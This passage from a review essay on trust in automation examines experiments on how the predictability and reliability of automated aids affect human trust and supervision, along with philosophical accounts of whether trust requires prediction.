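These problems also affect the original experiment, at least in part. It compared a large constant fault with a small random one, so both the size and the predictability of the fault changed at once. It also had even fewer operators, so its result is even less certain.

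### Which ground of trust came first?

Muir and Moray found that the best guide to an operator's overall trust in the pump was at first ratings of faith, later dependability, and finally predictability. Muir had expected the opposite order. Lee and See's explanation is that trust followed the information available at each stage, since operators had read what the automation was for before they had seen much of what it did.

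In the replication, dependability was the best predictor of overall trust throughout. At four points between the first use of the automatic pump and the main experiment, ratings of dependability alone accounted for 86% to 92% of the variation in overall trust. Predictability accounted for 42% to 83%, and faith for 26% to 69%. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records it as a failed replication. In a further pasteuriser experiment by Jieun Lee, with men and women studying engineering, dependability was again mostly the best predictor, but faith was the best among students who felt they understood how all parts of the plant worked.

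This does not show that people care little about predictability. The question on dependability is nearly the same as the question on overall trust, so the answers should agree. An operator can judge how predictable the pump's movements are without judging whether the pump is good. The ratings also overlapped too much to separate well in an analysis of nine people.

Lee offers two other explanations. The first is that her students used the automatic pump about 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original study, perhaps because people had grown used to automation since the 1980s or because the students found manual control hard. The second is that mistakes in a simulation have no real consequences. She cites *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe and colleagues, 2018), which found that predictability was an important factor in trust among professional rail operators. People responsible for real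 trains have more reason than students to care about what the automation will do next.

### The same failure rate in different patterns

A fairer test changes only the pattern of failures. In *Dynamics of Trust in Automated Systems Dependent on Occurrence Patterns of Malfunctions*, Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2000) kept the total failure rate constant while malfunctions came either one after another or at intervals. Successive malfunctions lowered trust, but spaced ones had little effect. They inferred trust from behaviour, such as how long people took to decide and how often they stepped in, rather than only from what people said about the system. Experienced people regained trust quickly after a run of malfunctions, while less experienced people's trust went up and down before it settled.

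*Trust in and use of automation* (Itoh, Abe and Tanaka, 1999) reports an earlier experiment by the same group. After continuous malfunctions, operators eventually stopped relying on the automation even in situations it could handle easily, and the effect lasted longer after a longer run of failures. After one or a few isolated malfunctions, some operators avoided the automation only when conditions were difficult for it. Operators who experienced a larger number of isolated failures seemed to become less sensitive to them.

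Runs of failures damaged trust more than scattered failures did, even though runs are in one way easier to predict, since after three failures in a row a user can reasonably expect a fourth. This is therefore not evidence that people trust predictable faults more. The loss of trust may be sensible, because a machine in the middle of a bad run is not going to help. Trust that falls during the run and recovers afterwards has high temporal specificity, in Lee and See's terms. The refusal to use the automation later for easy work seems less sensible.

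*Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) came closer to isolating predictability. Thirty people played a game in which they shot down missiles to protect cities. A software agent helped them aim, and they could take over the crosshair at any time. Two of the agents hit about 70% of the missiles when they played alone, and two hit about 30%. In each pair, one agent had a consistent bias, for example always aiming above and to the right of the target, while the other missed in random directions. Every player played three 90-second rounds with each agent and rated their trust in it from 1 to 11 after each round.

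| Agent | Trust rating | Missiles destroyed with the player | Seconds per round the player took control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better aim, consistent bias | 7.8 | 82% | 5 |
| Better aim, random misses | 6.3 | 72% | 11 |
| Worse aim, consistent bias | 2.2 | 60% | 24 |
| Worse aim, random misses | 2.2 | 58% | 28 |

Among the agents with better aim, people trusted the predictable one significantly more, by 1.5 points. Among those with worse aim, predictability made no difference to trust. Without an agent, players destroyed 64% of the missiles, so both of the worse agents were a hindrance, even when players knew which way the agent would miss. Players found the predictable one of the two slightly less tiring to work with.

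Reliability mattered far more than predictability in this experiment. Average trust was almost five points higher when the agent's aim was better, but less than one point higher when its errors were consistent rather than random. A flawless agent scored 10.6. However, Daronnat and colleagues report a larger test statistic for the overall effect of predictability than for that of reliability, which is hard to reconcile with these ratings.

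The experiment also does not show why players trusted the predictable agent more. The two better agents performed equally well alone, but players destroyed ten percentage points more missiles when working with the consistent one. They may have trusted it more because they knew where it would miss, or just because they got better results with it. Lee and Moray's equation has the same ambiguity. Resolving it would require a task where people can foresee the errors but cannot use that knowledge to improve the result.

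### Telling people about faults in advance

According to Lee and See, Victor Riley (1994) found that people rely on faulty automation if they already know about the fault. Reliance is not the same as trust, but the finding suggests that people tolerate a fault more readily when they expect it.

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003), students examined photographs of terrain and used an automated aid to help them decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They first assumed the aid was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when the aid's performance did not justify them.

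That last result is a problem for anyone who hopes to earn trust by making faults understandable. Explaining why a machine makes an error is useful if it helps users tell which answers are wrong. If the explanation only makes the error seem excusable, users trust the machine more but are no better at catching the next error.

Jieun Lee describes mixed results from studies of automated driving. Du and colleagues (2019) found that drivers trusted a car more when they received information about the automation before a failure rather than afterwards. But Hergeth and colleagues (2016) found lower trust among drivers who had heard about the system's limits beforehand, and Beggiato and Krems (2013) found that an introduction covering possible critical situations lowered initial trust. Victor and colleagues (2018) reported that a detailed description led to too much trust.

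These results are less contradictory than they appear. A warning about a fault helps drivers predict when the system is likely to fail, but it may also show drivers who assumed the system never failed that it does. Trust could therefore rise or fall, depending on what the driver believed before the warning. The designer may want trust to drop after an honest warning.

Lee tested this in a driving simulator by comparing two kinds of failure. A *limitation* is a known part of the system's design that a driver can learn about in advance, such as trouble detecting lane markings in bad weather. A *malfunction* is a hardware or software fault that the driver hasn't been warned about. She expected trust to recover after a limitation but not after a malfunction. Overall, she concluded that drivers cared more about whether a failure put them at serious risk than about which kind it was, and that trust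 could recover after further driving without errors.

In two simulator experiments, Kraus and colleagues (2019, *The more you know*) found that drivers' trust fell after a malfunction and also after the car asked them to take over. In both cases it recovered as the drive went on. A takeover request gives the driver notice of a failure, so notice alone is not enough to prevent a loss of trust, though it may still prevent a crash.

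### Errors that look easy, and errors that come early

In *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust in automated aids*, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with the help of an aid. The aid missed easy-to-see targets for some people and difficult ones for others. People whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less, disagreed with it more on difficult targets, and performed worse overall.

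Both aids followed a rule, so a user could in principle have predicted either one. An aid that misses only easy targets would be very useful, since the user can handle those alone and leave the hard ones to the aid. But people tend to assume that anything that fails at an easy task will also fail at a hard one. That assumption works quite well for human colleagues. When it is wrong about a machine, the user loses trust in the machine on hard tasks, where it would have helped.

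A person's confidence in their own ability has a related effect. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Drivers who know the streets can see at once that a route is bad, while a visitor may follow it without ever finding out.

The timing of errors also affects trust. In work by Fox and Boehm-Davis (1998), which Lee and See also review, trust held up better when an aid's reliability started high and fell than when it started low and rose. People who began with a poor aid still trusted and used it less after it improved. People can therefore trust two aids differently even when both make the same total number of errors. Early failures may also keep people from using a machine long enough to learn when it fails.

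### What the meta-analyses can add

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, which should help in a literature where many samples are small. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock et al., 2011) drew on 29 studies of robots. Across the experiments, the average effect on trust was *d* = 0.71, where *d* is the difference between two conditions measured in standard deviations. The robot's characteristics, especially its performance, had the largest influence on trust. The surroundings had a moderate influence, and there was little evidence that the person's characteristics mattered.

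That figure combines several aspects of performance, including predictability, reliability, dependability, failure rates and false alarms, so it does not estimate the contribution of reliability alone. It gives a good idea of how much a robot's performance matters to trust, but it does not show how much of the effect would remain if the failure rate stayed the same and only the predictability of the failures changed.

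Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, pooled results from 65 articles on AI, including chatbots, robots and automated vehicles. Reliability significantly predicted trust, but so did how humanlike the system seemed, which has no direct connection with how well it works.

If the original experiments varied predictability and reliability together, larger samples will not separate their effects. The experiments by Abe and colleagues and by Daronnat and colleagues are more useful here because they held the failure rate or the hit rate steady, although each covers only one kind of task. Neither tested a machine like aid A from the earlier calculation, whose bad cases the user can recognise on sight.

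## Does predictability help people supervise a machine?

Supervising an automated system mostly means watching for errors and stepping in when they happen. People seem to do this better when they know which cases the system is likely to get wrong. Knowing how often it fails helps much less, and a constant failure rate can lead busy people to watch less closely.

### Steady reliability and missed failures

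*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. If the routine missed one, the person was supposed to catch it.

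Reliability here meant the share of malfunctions that the routine caught. For some people it stayed at 87.5% (14 out of every 16) or at 56.25% (9 out of 16). For others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability caught roughly a third of its failures, while people using one with alternating reliability caught roughly four-fifths. Parasuraman and colleagues attributed the difference to *complacency*, which means monitoring an automated system too little to notice its failures. When participants only had to watch the systems, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other work that competes for attention.

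As a rough calculation, if 16 malfunctions occur every ten minutes, a routine that always catches 87.5% of them lets 24 through in two hours. If the operator catches a third of those, 16 go unnoticed. The alternating routine lets 54 through, but an operator who catches four-fifths of them misses about 11. The less reliable routine would therefore leave fewer malfunctions undetected, because the operator watches it more closely.

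People did worse with the steadier machine. Its failure rate was constant, but knowing that rate didn't let an operator predict which malfunctions the routine would miss. The best possible Brier score for forecasting individual cases is 0.109 at 87.5% reliability and 0.246 at 56.25%. The alternating routine falls between the two, at 0.178 for an operator who has noticed the ten-minute cycle. The experiment therefore compared a machine that gave people no reason to change how often they looked with one whose reliability dropped at regular intervals, rather than a predictable machine with an unpredictable one.

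Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki have objected to the word "complacency" in work like this. An operator with several jobs ought to look least often at the one that needs the least attention, and even an operator who divides attention perfectly will sometimes miss a failure. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often the operator should look and then show that the operator looked less often than that. This is a good argument against blaming the operator, but missed failures still put the people who depend on the operator at risk.

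People do not always pay more attention to less reliable automation. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Eye tracking showed that people spread their attention about equally, although an operator who had learned those rates would presumably have looked most at the least reliable one. They detected failures at about the same rate on all three, and did worse when the workload was high. They also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, probably because a false alarm draws attention to itself.

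Similarly, Stephanie Merritt and colleagues (2015) studied people using an aid whose reliability varied between 80% and 95%. How closely a person's trust matched the aid's reliability had little to do with how well they performed or how many failures they caught.

### Telling operators when the automation will fail

Operators can supervise a machine better when its reliability depends on circumstances they can see. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants how the automation's reliability varied with context, then compared the results with earlier experiments whose participants had been told nothing about reliability. The informed participants were significantly better at detecting failures when reliability was constant and high, the condition in which people usually monitor badly. The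 researchers concluded that people who understood the automation better had divided their attention more efficiently.

This suggests that people can avoid complacency without constantly monitoring everything, as long as they know when to look. However, comparing the results with earlier experiments is weaker evidence than testing a control group at the same time, because the two groups of participants may have differed in other ways.

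Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, found a more mixed result among air traffic controllers using a tool that helped them spot aircraft on conflicting paths. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "free flight" scenarios, where some aircraft left their flight plans. One group learned in brief training beforehand that the tool would do worse in free flight.

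The trained controllers trusted the tool less in free flight, as they should have, but their overall performance was no better than the untrained group's. They detected more real conflicts and also reported more conflicts that did not exist, so the training mainly made them more willing to report a conflict. That might still be useful in air traffic control, where a missed conflict can kill people and a false alarm usually wastes a little time and fuel.

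The trained controllers were also more likely overall to accept the tool's judgements without question, which Masalonis considered mostly appropriate. Perhaps knowing where the tool was weak made them more comfortable with it elsewhere. Among untrained controllers, those who trusted the tool more also accepted its judgements more readily, but the trained group showed no such relationship. The trained controllers may have relied on what they knew about the situation rather than on a general feeling about the tool.

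A machine that warns people where to look can fail too. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested this in simulated air traffic control. One aid highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict, while a more advanced one took over more of the decision. People were worse at catching failures of the advanced aid when the highlighting had also failed, apparently because they relied on it to show them where to look. The researchers concluded that providing both aids could help if the highlighting stayed reliable but do harm if it didn't.

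### Learning where an AI makes mistakes

Users often have to learn from experience when a system will fail, because nobody can tell them. Bansal and colleagues studied how people do this with the game whose payoffs made an 80% reliable aid worthless to anyone who couldn't foresee its errors. Online workers played inspectors on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective, and the worker could accept its answer or press a button that computed the right answer but earned nothing.

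The workers couldn't judge the objects themselves, because the rule for what counted as defective was random. They could earn money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong (its error boundary). They saw the result after every choice. Each condition had 25 workers, but the researchers left out the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, so the results may slightly overstate how well the workers did.

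On average, workers got closer to the best possible score as they played, but one worker's record shows how uneven the learning could be. The machine, Marvin, was wrong about small circles of any colour. The worker first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, then went back to accepting its answer on a small red one. She worked out that colour was irrelevant only after that. Most of her mistakes came before round 45. If each decision affected a patient, that many mistakes could do serious harm.

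Several features of the task made the boundary easier or harder to learn:

- **Complexity.** Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles.
- **Number of visible features.** Scores generally fell when the objects had more features, because there were more possible rules to consider.
- **Specificity.** With the number of features held fixed, scores rose when more features were needed to define the failures, because the errors were then confined to a narrower set of objects.
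- **Randomness.** Workers learned more slowly when Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule. As long as it was always right about everything else, the share of workers making the best choice still rose over time.

The exception was a condition in which Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others. The share of workers making the best choice stayed close to 50% throughout. Errors on both sides of the boundary clearly confuse people, but the payoffs may also have contributed. Accepting Marvin's answer on an object that didn't fit the rule earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin was always right about those objects. Workers therefore had much less to gain from learning the rule, and the occasional loss of 16 cents would have made the rule look wrong.

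Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should sometimes accept a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier to learn. The game in their experiment supports this in principle, but players got immediate feedback and had only a few features to consider. A doctor who follows an AI's advice may not find out for months whether it was right.

Developers can shorten the process by testing the system and telling users what they find. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested *behavior descriptions*, which are short accounts of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. In its experiments, 225 people judged reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. The descriptions could improve the accuracy of people and AI working together. They helped people spot the AI's failures and encouraged them to rely on it where it performed well.

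Knowing about an error is not always enough to correct it. A person who rightly suspects that an answer about tax law is wrong still needs to know enough tax law to fix it. Stringham (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught people the failure patterns of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The teaching helped people anticipate when a model was likely to be wrong, but did not show a similar benefit for the accuracy of the person and the model together.

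### Alarms that miss and alarms that cry wolf

Failures can also be partly predictable because a system tends to make one kind of error. An alarm, for example, can sound when nothing is wrong or stay silent when something is. Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. *Compliance* is acting when it sounds, and *reliance*, in Meyer's narrower sense, is carrying on with other work while it is silent.

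An overall reliability figure can hide the difference. Suppose a system makes 1,000 checks and a real fault is present in 20 of them. Its alarm detects 90% of the faults and sounds by mistake in 5% of the other checks:

| | Fault present | No fault | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm sounds** | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| **Alarm silent** | 2 | 931 | 99.8% |

The alarm is right in 949 of 1,000 checks, or about 95%, yet nearly three out of four alerts are false. An operator who knows only the 95% figure will be surprised by this, but one who knows the table will expect most alerts to be false and can safely relax when the alarm is silent.

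Researchers have found that people adjust differently to false alarms and misses. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) describes two experiments in which people flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems. It proposes that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked where pilots looked when they had no aid, a perfect aid, or an aid that was 60% reliable and prone to either false alerts or misses. Eye movements are a good way to study reliance in Meyer's sense, because a person who relies on a silent alarm gives no other visible response.

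*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) describes compliance and reliance as "separate, but related, forms of trust". It found that false alarms affected both how people responded to alerts (compliance) and how far they relaxed their precautions when there was no alert (reliance). Someone who has seen an alarm go off repeatedly for no reason may well also doubt that silence means nothing is wrong.

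One possible explanation for the different effects of false alarms and misses was that people notice false alarms more. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested this by making both kinds of error equally noticeable to 68 people who monitored drones with a collision avoidance aid. Trust then fell by similar amounts for both, but people still complied more with the aid that tended to miss and relied more on the one that tended to give false alarms.

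Both groups behaved sensibly. If most of an alarm's errors are failures to sound, it is worth believing when it does sound. A trust questionnaire would not have revealed this, because its results were about the same for two aids that people used in opposite ways.

### Is an unreliable aid worse than none?

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, pooled results from 20 studies that compared people using an imperfect aid with people using none. Performance rose with the aid's reliability. At about 70% reliability, people did as well with the aid as without it, and below that they did worse. Reliability also mattered more when the workload was high. Busy people are likely to rely on a bad aid even though they could in principle ignore it.

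The 70% figure has become a rule of thumb, but later experiments give it only rough support. In *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, Xu, Ma and colleagues had people identify types of vehicle. A 90% reliable system saved them time and made the work feel easier, and a 70% reliable one still helped somewhat. In another experiment, people using alarms that tended to miss events monitored better than an unaided group even at 68.75% reliability, but they had to concentrate harder and did relatively worse on a second task.

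There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that any single threshold could apply everywhere. On a yes-or-no task, an aid that is right 70% of the time would help somebody who is right 60% of the time alone, and would mislead somebody who is right 80% of the time if they followed it. The threshold also depends on whether the user can foresee the failures. Subtracting the operator's unaided accuracy *h* from the earlier formula for a predictable aid with reliability *p* gives a gain of

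*p* + (1 − *p*)*h* − *h* = *p*(1 − *h*).

This is never negative, so even an aid that is right 30% of the time would help a little.

In practice, taking cases back from a machine requires effort, and in Daronnat and colleagues' missile game, an agent with poor aim hindered players even when its errors were consistent. Predictability can lower the reliability a machine needs to be useful, but probably not to zero if the machine gets in the way whenever it is wrong.

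### When reliability changes

An operator's knowledge of a machine can go out of date. One online experiment, with 98 people recruited mostly through Dalhousie University in Canada, studied gradual changes in the reliability of an automated aid. In each trial, people saw a field of blue and orange squares for just over a second and judged which colour was more common after receiving the aid's recommendation. Over 300 trials, the aid improved from 50% to 100% reliability for one group and declined from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants received no feedback on whether they or the aid had been right.

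Trust started high and then fell in the group whose aid became less reliable, but it also fell in the group whose aid improved. In a second experiment, where the aid's reliability rose from 70% to 100%, trust did rise. People seem to go on distrusting an aid that is right only half the time at first, even when it later becomes perfect. The lack of feedback must have made the improvement harder to see. Reliability had more influence on trust among people who were confident in their own judgement, perhaps because they were more willing to treat a disagreement as the aid's mistake.

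Small declines are harder to notice. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was at first either 75% or 90% reliable. After a training phase, the aid's reliability either stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points, and people weren't told which. They checked its answers for 100 trials and pressed a button if they thought it had got worse.

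The researchers then estimated how large a drop would lead half of the people to report a failure. After 100 trials, the estimates were 2.5 points for the 75% aid and 4.6 points for the 90% aid. After 20 trials, they were 18 and 16 points, but these are extrapolations, since no aid in the experiment dropped by more than 10 points.

Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record makes people treat the first extra errors as bad luck. This fits the complacency findings, but the thresholds make people with the 90% aid look less perceptive than they were. The fitted model also gives the chance that a typical person reports a failure within 100 trials:

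| Initial reliability | No drop | 5-point drop | 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **75%** | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| **90%** | 9% | 55% | 94% |

Nearly a third of people with the 75% reliable aid would report a decline that had not happened. Their threshold is low partly because they were quick to press the button even without a decline. People with the 90% reliable aid were better at telling a real 10-point drop from no drop, as statistics would predict. A 10-point drop doubles that aid's errors, from about 10 in 100 trials to about 20. The 75% reliable aid's errors rise from 25 to 35, and the number of errors varies more by chance.

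The participants had been told to look for a decline and had no other task. A radiologist with a full list of patients would probably take longer to notice one, and might see many wrong results first.

### Mutual predictability in teams

Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, argue that people and machines that work together must be able to predict each other. When two people carry a sofa downstairs, for example, either can cause an accident by stopping without warning. People and machines also need to share enough knowledge to understand each other, and each must be able to redirect the other when plans change.

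The machine also has to anticipate the person. Klein and colleagues add that making a machine more adaptable can make it harder for its partners to predict. Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) developed these ideas into a method called *coactive design*, in which designers make sure that each partner can see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it when necessary.

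The complacency experiment is consistent with this view, even though people watched a steady machine less carefully than a changeable one. The automated routine gave no sign when it had missed a malfunction, and the operator could not foresee when it would miss one. Klein and colleagues would expect teamwork with such a machine to go badly.

If a machine does what its supervisor expects 999 times out of 1,000, the supervisor has good reason to attend to something else and will be poorly prepared to respond the one time it doesn't. Designers who make a machine's everyday behaviour smoother and more regular could therefore make it easier to work with but harder to supervise. To help the supervisor, they would also have to make its failures foreseeable, or at least obvious when they happen.

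There is little direct evidence on whether the team approach solves this. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review, reports that human teams perform better when their members understand the task and the team in similar ways. It remains unclear how a person and an AI would form such a shared understanding, or how to measure it. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) also notes that little earlier research has compared patterns of AI errors.

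## Does trust require predictability?

Muir's theory of trust in machines came from research on couples, but philosophers and sociologists have also written about trust between people. They disagree about whether one person can trust another without being able to predict what they will do. Some define trust as a kind of prediction, while others think people need trust only where they cannot predict. People can certainly trust someone whose next act they cannot predict, but it is much harder to make sense of trusting someone without any expectations about their character or skill.

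### Is predictability enough?

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier uses Immanuel Kant's neighbours to separate trust from reliance. According to legend, Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use his daily walk as a clock. They relied on him and could predict him very well. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down. For Baier, trusting someone means relying on their good will, and the neighbours relied only on Kant's habits. Similarly, a blackmailer relies on the victim's fear and a comedian on the audience's reactions, but neither has to trust anyone.

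Most later philosophers have distinguished trust from reliance by asking whether a failure could betray someone or only disappoint them. Baier herself wrote more loosely that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most of the literature ignores the second half of that phrase.

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) make a similar case about the workplace. A colleague who always ignores other people's needs is predictable, but nobody would want him to divide up a bonus. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is also predictable, which is why staff keep bad news to themselves. Good behaviour can also be predictable because of outside factors, such as strict controls, and people may refuse to depend on that person once the controls are removed.

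These examples refute the view that trust and predictability are the same thing, but not the view that trust is a prediction of *helpful* behaviour. The sociologist Diego Gambetta proposed roughly the latter in 1988. For him, trusting someone means thinking it likely enough that they will do something beneficial, or at least harmless, to consider cooperating with them. Mayer and colleagues list Gambetta among the writers whose definitions overlap with predictability, but he would agree that nobody should trust the selfish colleague, who is unlikely to do anything helpful. Kant's neighbours are a better counterexample to Gambetta's view, because Kant's walk was both likely and useful to them.

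Mayer and colleagues also deny only that predictability is enough for trust. Their definition includes a prediction, because the truster expects the other party to perform a particular action that matters to the truster, but it adds a willingness to be vulnerable.

### Trust as a prediction

Gambetta treated trust as a subjective probability, meaning a person's own estimate of how likely something is. It runs from 0 for complete distrust to 1 for complete trust, and how high it has to be depends on the situation. Another sociologist, James Coleman, wrote the decision as a bet in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). If *G* is what the truster gains when the other person comes through, *L* is what they lose otherwise, and *p* is the probability of the good result, then trusting pays on average when

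*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If the possible loss is nine times the possible gain, for example, *p* has to be above 90%.

Russell Hardin (2002) explained where such a prediction might come from. On his *encapsulated interest* account, people are trustworthy when they want a relationship to continue and therefore treat the other person's interests as part of their own. Suppose a garage makes £50 a year from a regular customer and could make £200 by charging her for a repair it never did. If she would find out and leave, the garage can expect to make more by being honest if it would otherwise keep her for more than four years. She can predict honest service without knowing the mechanic's feelings, though she should be more careful if the garage is about to close.

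The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* raises an objection to Hardin with the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He has an interest in the relationship and serves most of their interests, so Hardin would have to call him trustworthy. The women would disagree if they knew his reasons, even though they could still predict his behaviour just as well.

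Martin Hollis, in *Trust Within Reason* (1998), and Paul Faulkner, in *Knowledge on Trust* (2011), allow for more than one sense of trust. In the *predictive* sense, one person trusts another to do something if they depend on it and predict that it will happen. Kant's neighbours trusted him in this sense, much as sailors trust the tide. The other sense involves a *normative* expectation about what someone ought to do. A teacher may expect all thirty pupils to hand in an essay on Monday but predict that only twenty-five will. If twenty-five do, the prediction was right, but the other five have still failed to do what the teacher expected of them.

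Predictive trust requires a prediction by definition, so the dispute is about whether the richer kind of trust does too. One reason to think it does is that reliance responds to practical reasons and trust does not, as *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* notes. A traveller who stands to win £1,000 by following a stranger's directions can follow them for the money, but the prize cannot make her trust the stranger, though evidence that the stranger knows the town might. Beliefs also respond to evidence but not to prizes, which suggests that trust contains a belief about what the other person will do.

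### Trust without a prediction

Richard Holton (1994) argued that people can decide to trust someone without believing that the person will come through. In a *trust fall*, members of a drama class let themselves drop into each other's arms without knowing whether anyone will catch them. A shopkeeper may let a new employee with a conviction for theft run the till without believing that he is honest. Holton defined trust as reliance from the *participant stance*, the attitude people take to those they hold responsible for their actions. People who take this stance are ready to feel betrayed if the other person lets them down and grateful if the person does not. In his view, relying on someone only requires planning as though they will come through.

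Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, replies that people do trust falls because they do not yet trust each other. He cites Pamela Hieronymi's similar explanation that they are only *entrusting*, or acting as if they trusted in order to build trust. This fits the drama class well but the shopkeeper less well, since he may be ready to feel betrayed if money goes missing.

The shopkeeper may also hope that responsibility will change the employee. H. J. N. Horsburgh (1960) called this *therapeutic trust*, which people give to make someone more trustworthy. Victoria McGeer's example is parents who leave teenagers in charge of the house or the car. They believe the teenagers may well abuse their trust, but hope being trusted will make them more responsible in time. Karen Jones explains such cases through normative expectation, where the parents expect good behaviour *of* the teenagers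 without predicting it.

Whether this is full trust is debatable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a failure would disappoint these parents but probably not betray them, so by the usual test they were only relying. By Baier's looser wording, they may have been trusting, because parents who come home to a wrecked living room may well feel let down, even if they half expected it. Therapeutic trust may also need some evidence. McLeod (2020) says in *Notes to Trust* that if people cannot trust at will, they need at least a little evidence that the other person will prove trustworthy. Therapeutic trust therefore weakens the case that trust requires a confident prediction, but it does less to show that trust requires no evidence at all.

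Katherine Hawley (2014) defined trusting someone to do something as believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet that commitment. Her definition includes neither prediction nor motive. In her example, a man regularly brings too much lunch to work, and a colleague gets used to eating the leftovers. One day he is hungry and eats it all. The colleague's prediction was reasonable but wrong, and he has not betrayed her, because he never took on a commitment to feed her.

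Hawley explains why a broken promise feels different from a wrong forecast, but her account may still need forecasts. *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (2024) removes reliance from her account and defines trust as a belief about what would happen if one relied on the person, and that belief is still a conditional prediction.

### Trusting someone's judgement

Baier gives a further reason to separate trust from predicting acts. When people trust someone, they let that person take care of something they value, which usually includes making some decisions about it. A reader of her draft objected that a child who takes a letter to the corner mailbox has no decisions to make. Baier answered that the mailbox might be sealed, as some were in Washington on Inauguration Day. The parent trusts the child to do something sensible then, such as bringing the letter home instead of leaving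 it on the ledge. A parent who never thought about sealed mailboxes could not have predicted that response, but it is part of what they trusted the child to do.

Expert work is an even clearer example of trust without predictability. A householder with a leak calls a plumber because she does not know what should be done. If she could foresee each step and judge whether it was right, she would have little need for the plumber's judgement, though she might still need the tools.

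Discretion has limits that both sides normally understand. Baier's babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention. The truster therefore predicts some of the other person's behavior, mainly what they will *not* do. Someone who lends out a car does not have to predict the route, but *The Topology of Communities of Trust* describes the lender as taking it for granted that the borrower can drive in ordinary and "somewhat extraordinary" circumstances and won't drive drunk.

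### Does trust need some unpredictability?

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought trust had a purpose only because people cannot know the future. According to the editors' introduction to Luhmann (2017), *Trust and Power*, he began from the fact that the future holds far more possibilities than can come true. Anyone who tried to prepare for all of them could never act. Trust lets people set some of those possibilities aside, so that parents who hire a babysitter can go to the cinema without planning for everything she might do.

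It follows that certainty would make trust unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise states that nobody would need to trust people whose help was guaranteed. In a 1992 article quoted in ELCA's *The Moral Weight of Trust*, Baier concluded that an all-knowing God would be unable to trust anyone, because trust requires limited knowledge.

*Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000; first published in 1988) distinguishes trust from *confidence*. People who go for a Sunday walk are confident that no car will leave the road and hit them, and they do not consider the alternatives. People trust when they choose to take a risk they could have avoided, such as buying a used car, and would regret the choice if it went badly. Luhmann adds that the possible damage must be greater than the possible benefit, because otherwise people could simply calculate that the risk was acceptable.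 He says explicitly that the distinction between trust and confidence does not depend on how probable the bad result is.

In Coleman's formula, the threshold *L* / (*G* + *L*) is above one half when the potential loss *L* is greater than the potential gain *G*. In the cases Luhmann counts as trust, then, someone who weighed the odds would go ahead only if the other person was more likely than not to come through. Luhmann might answer that people who trust don't weigh the odds, but parents would not hire a babysitter who they thought would probably leave the baby alone.

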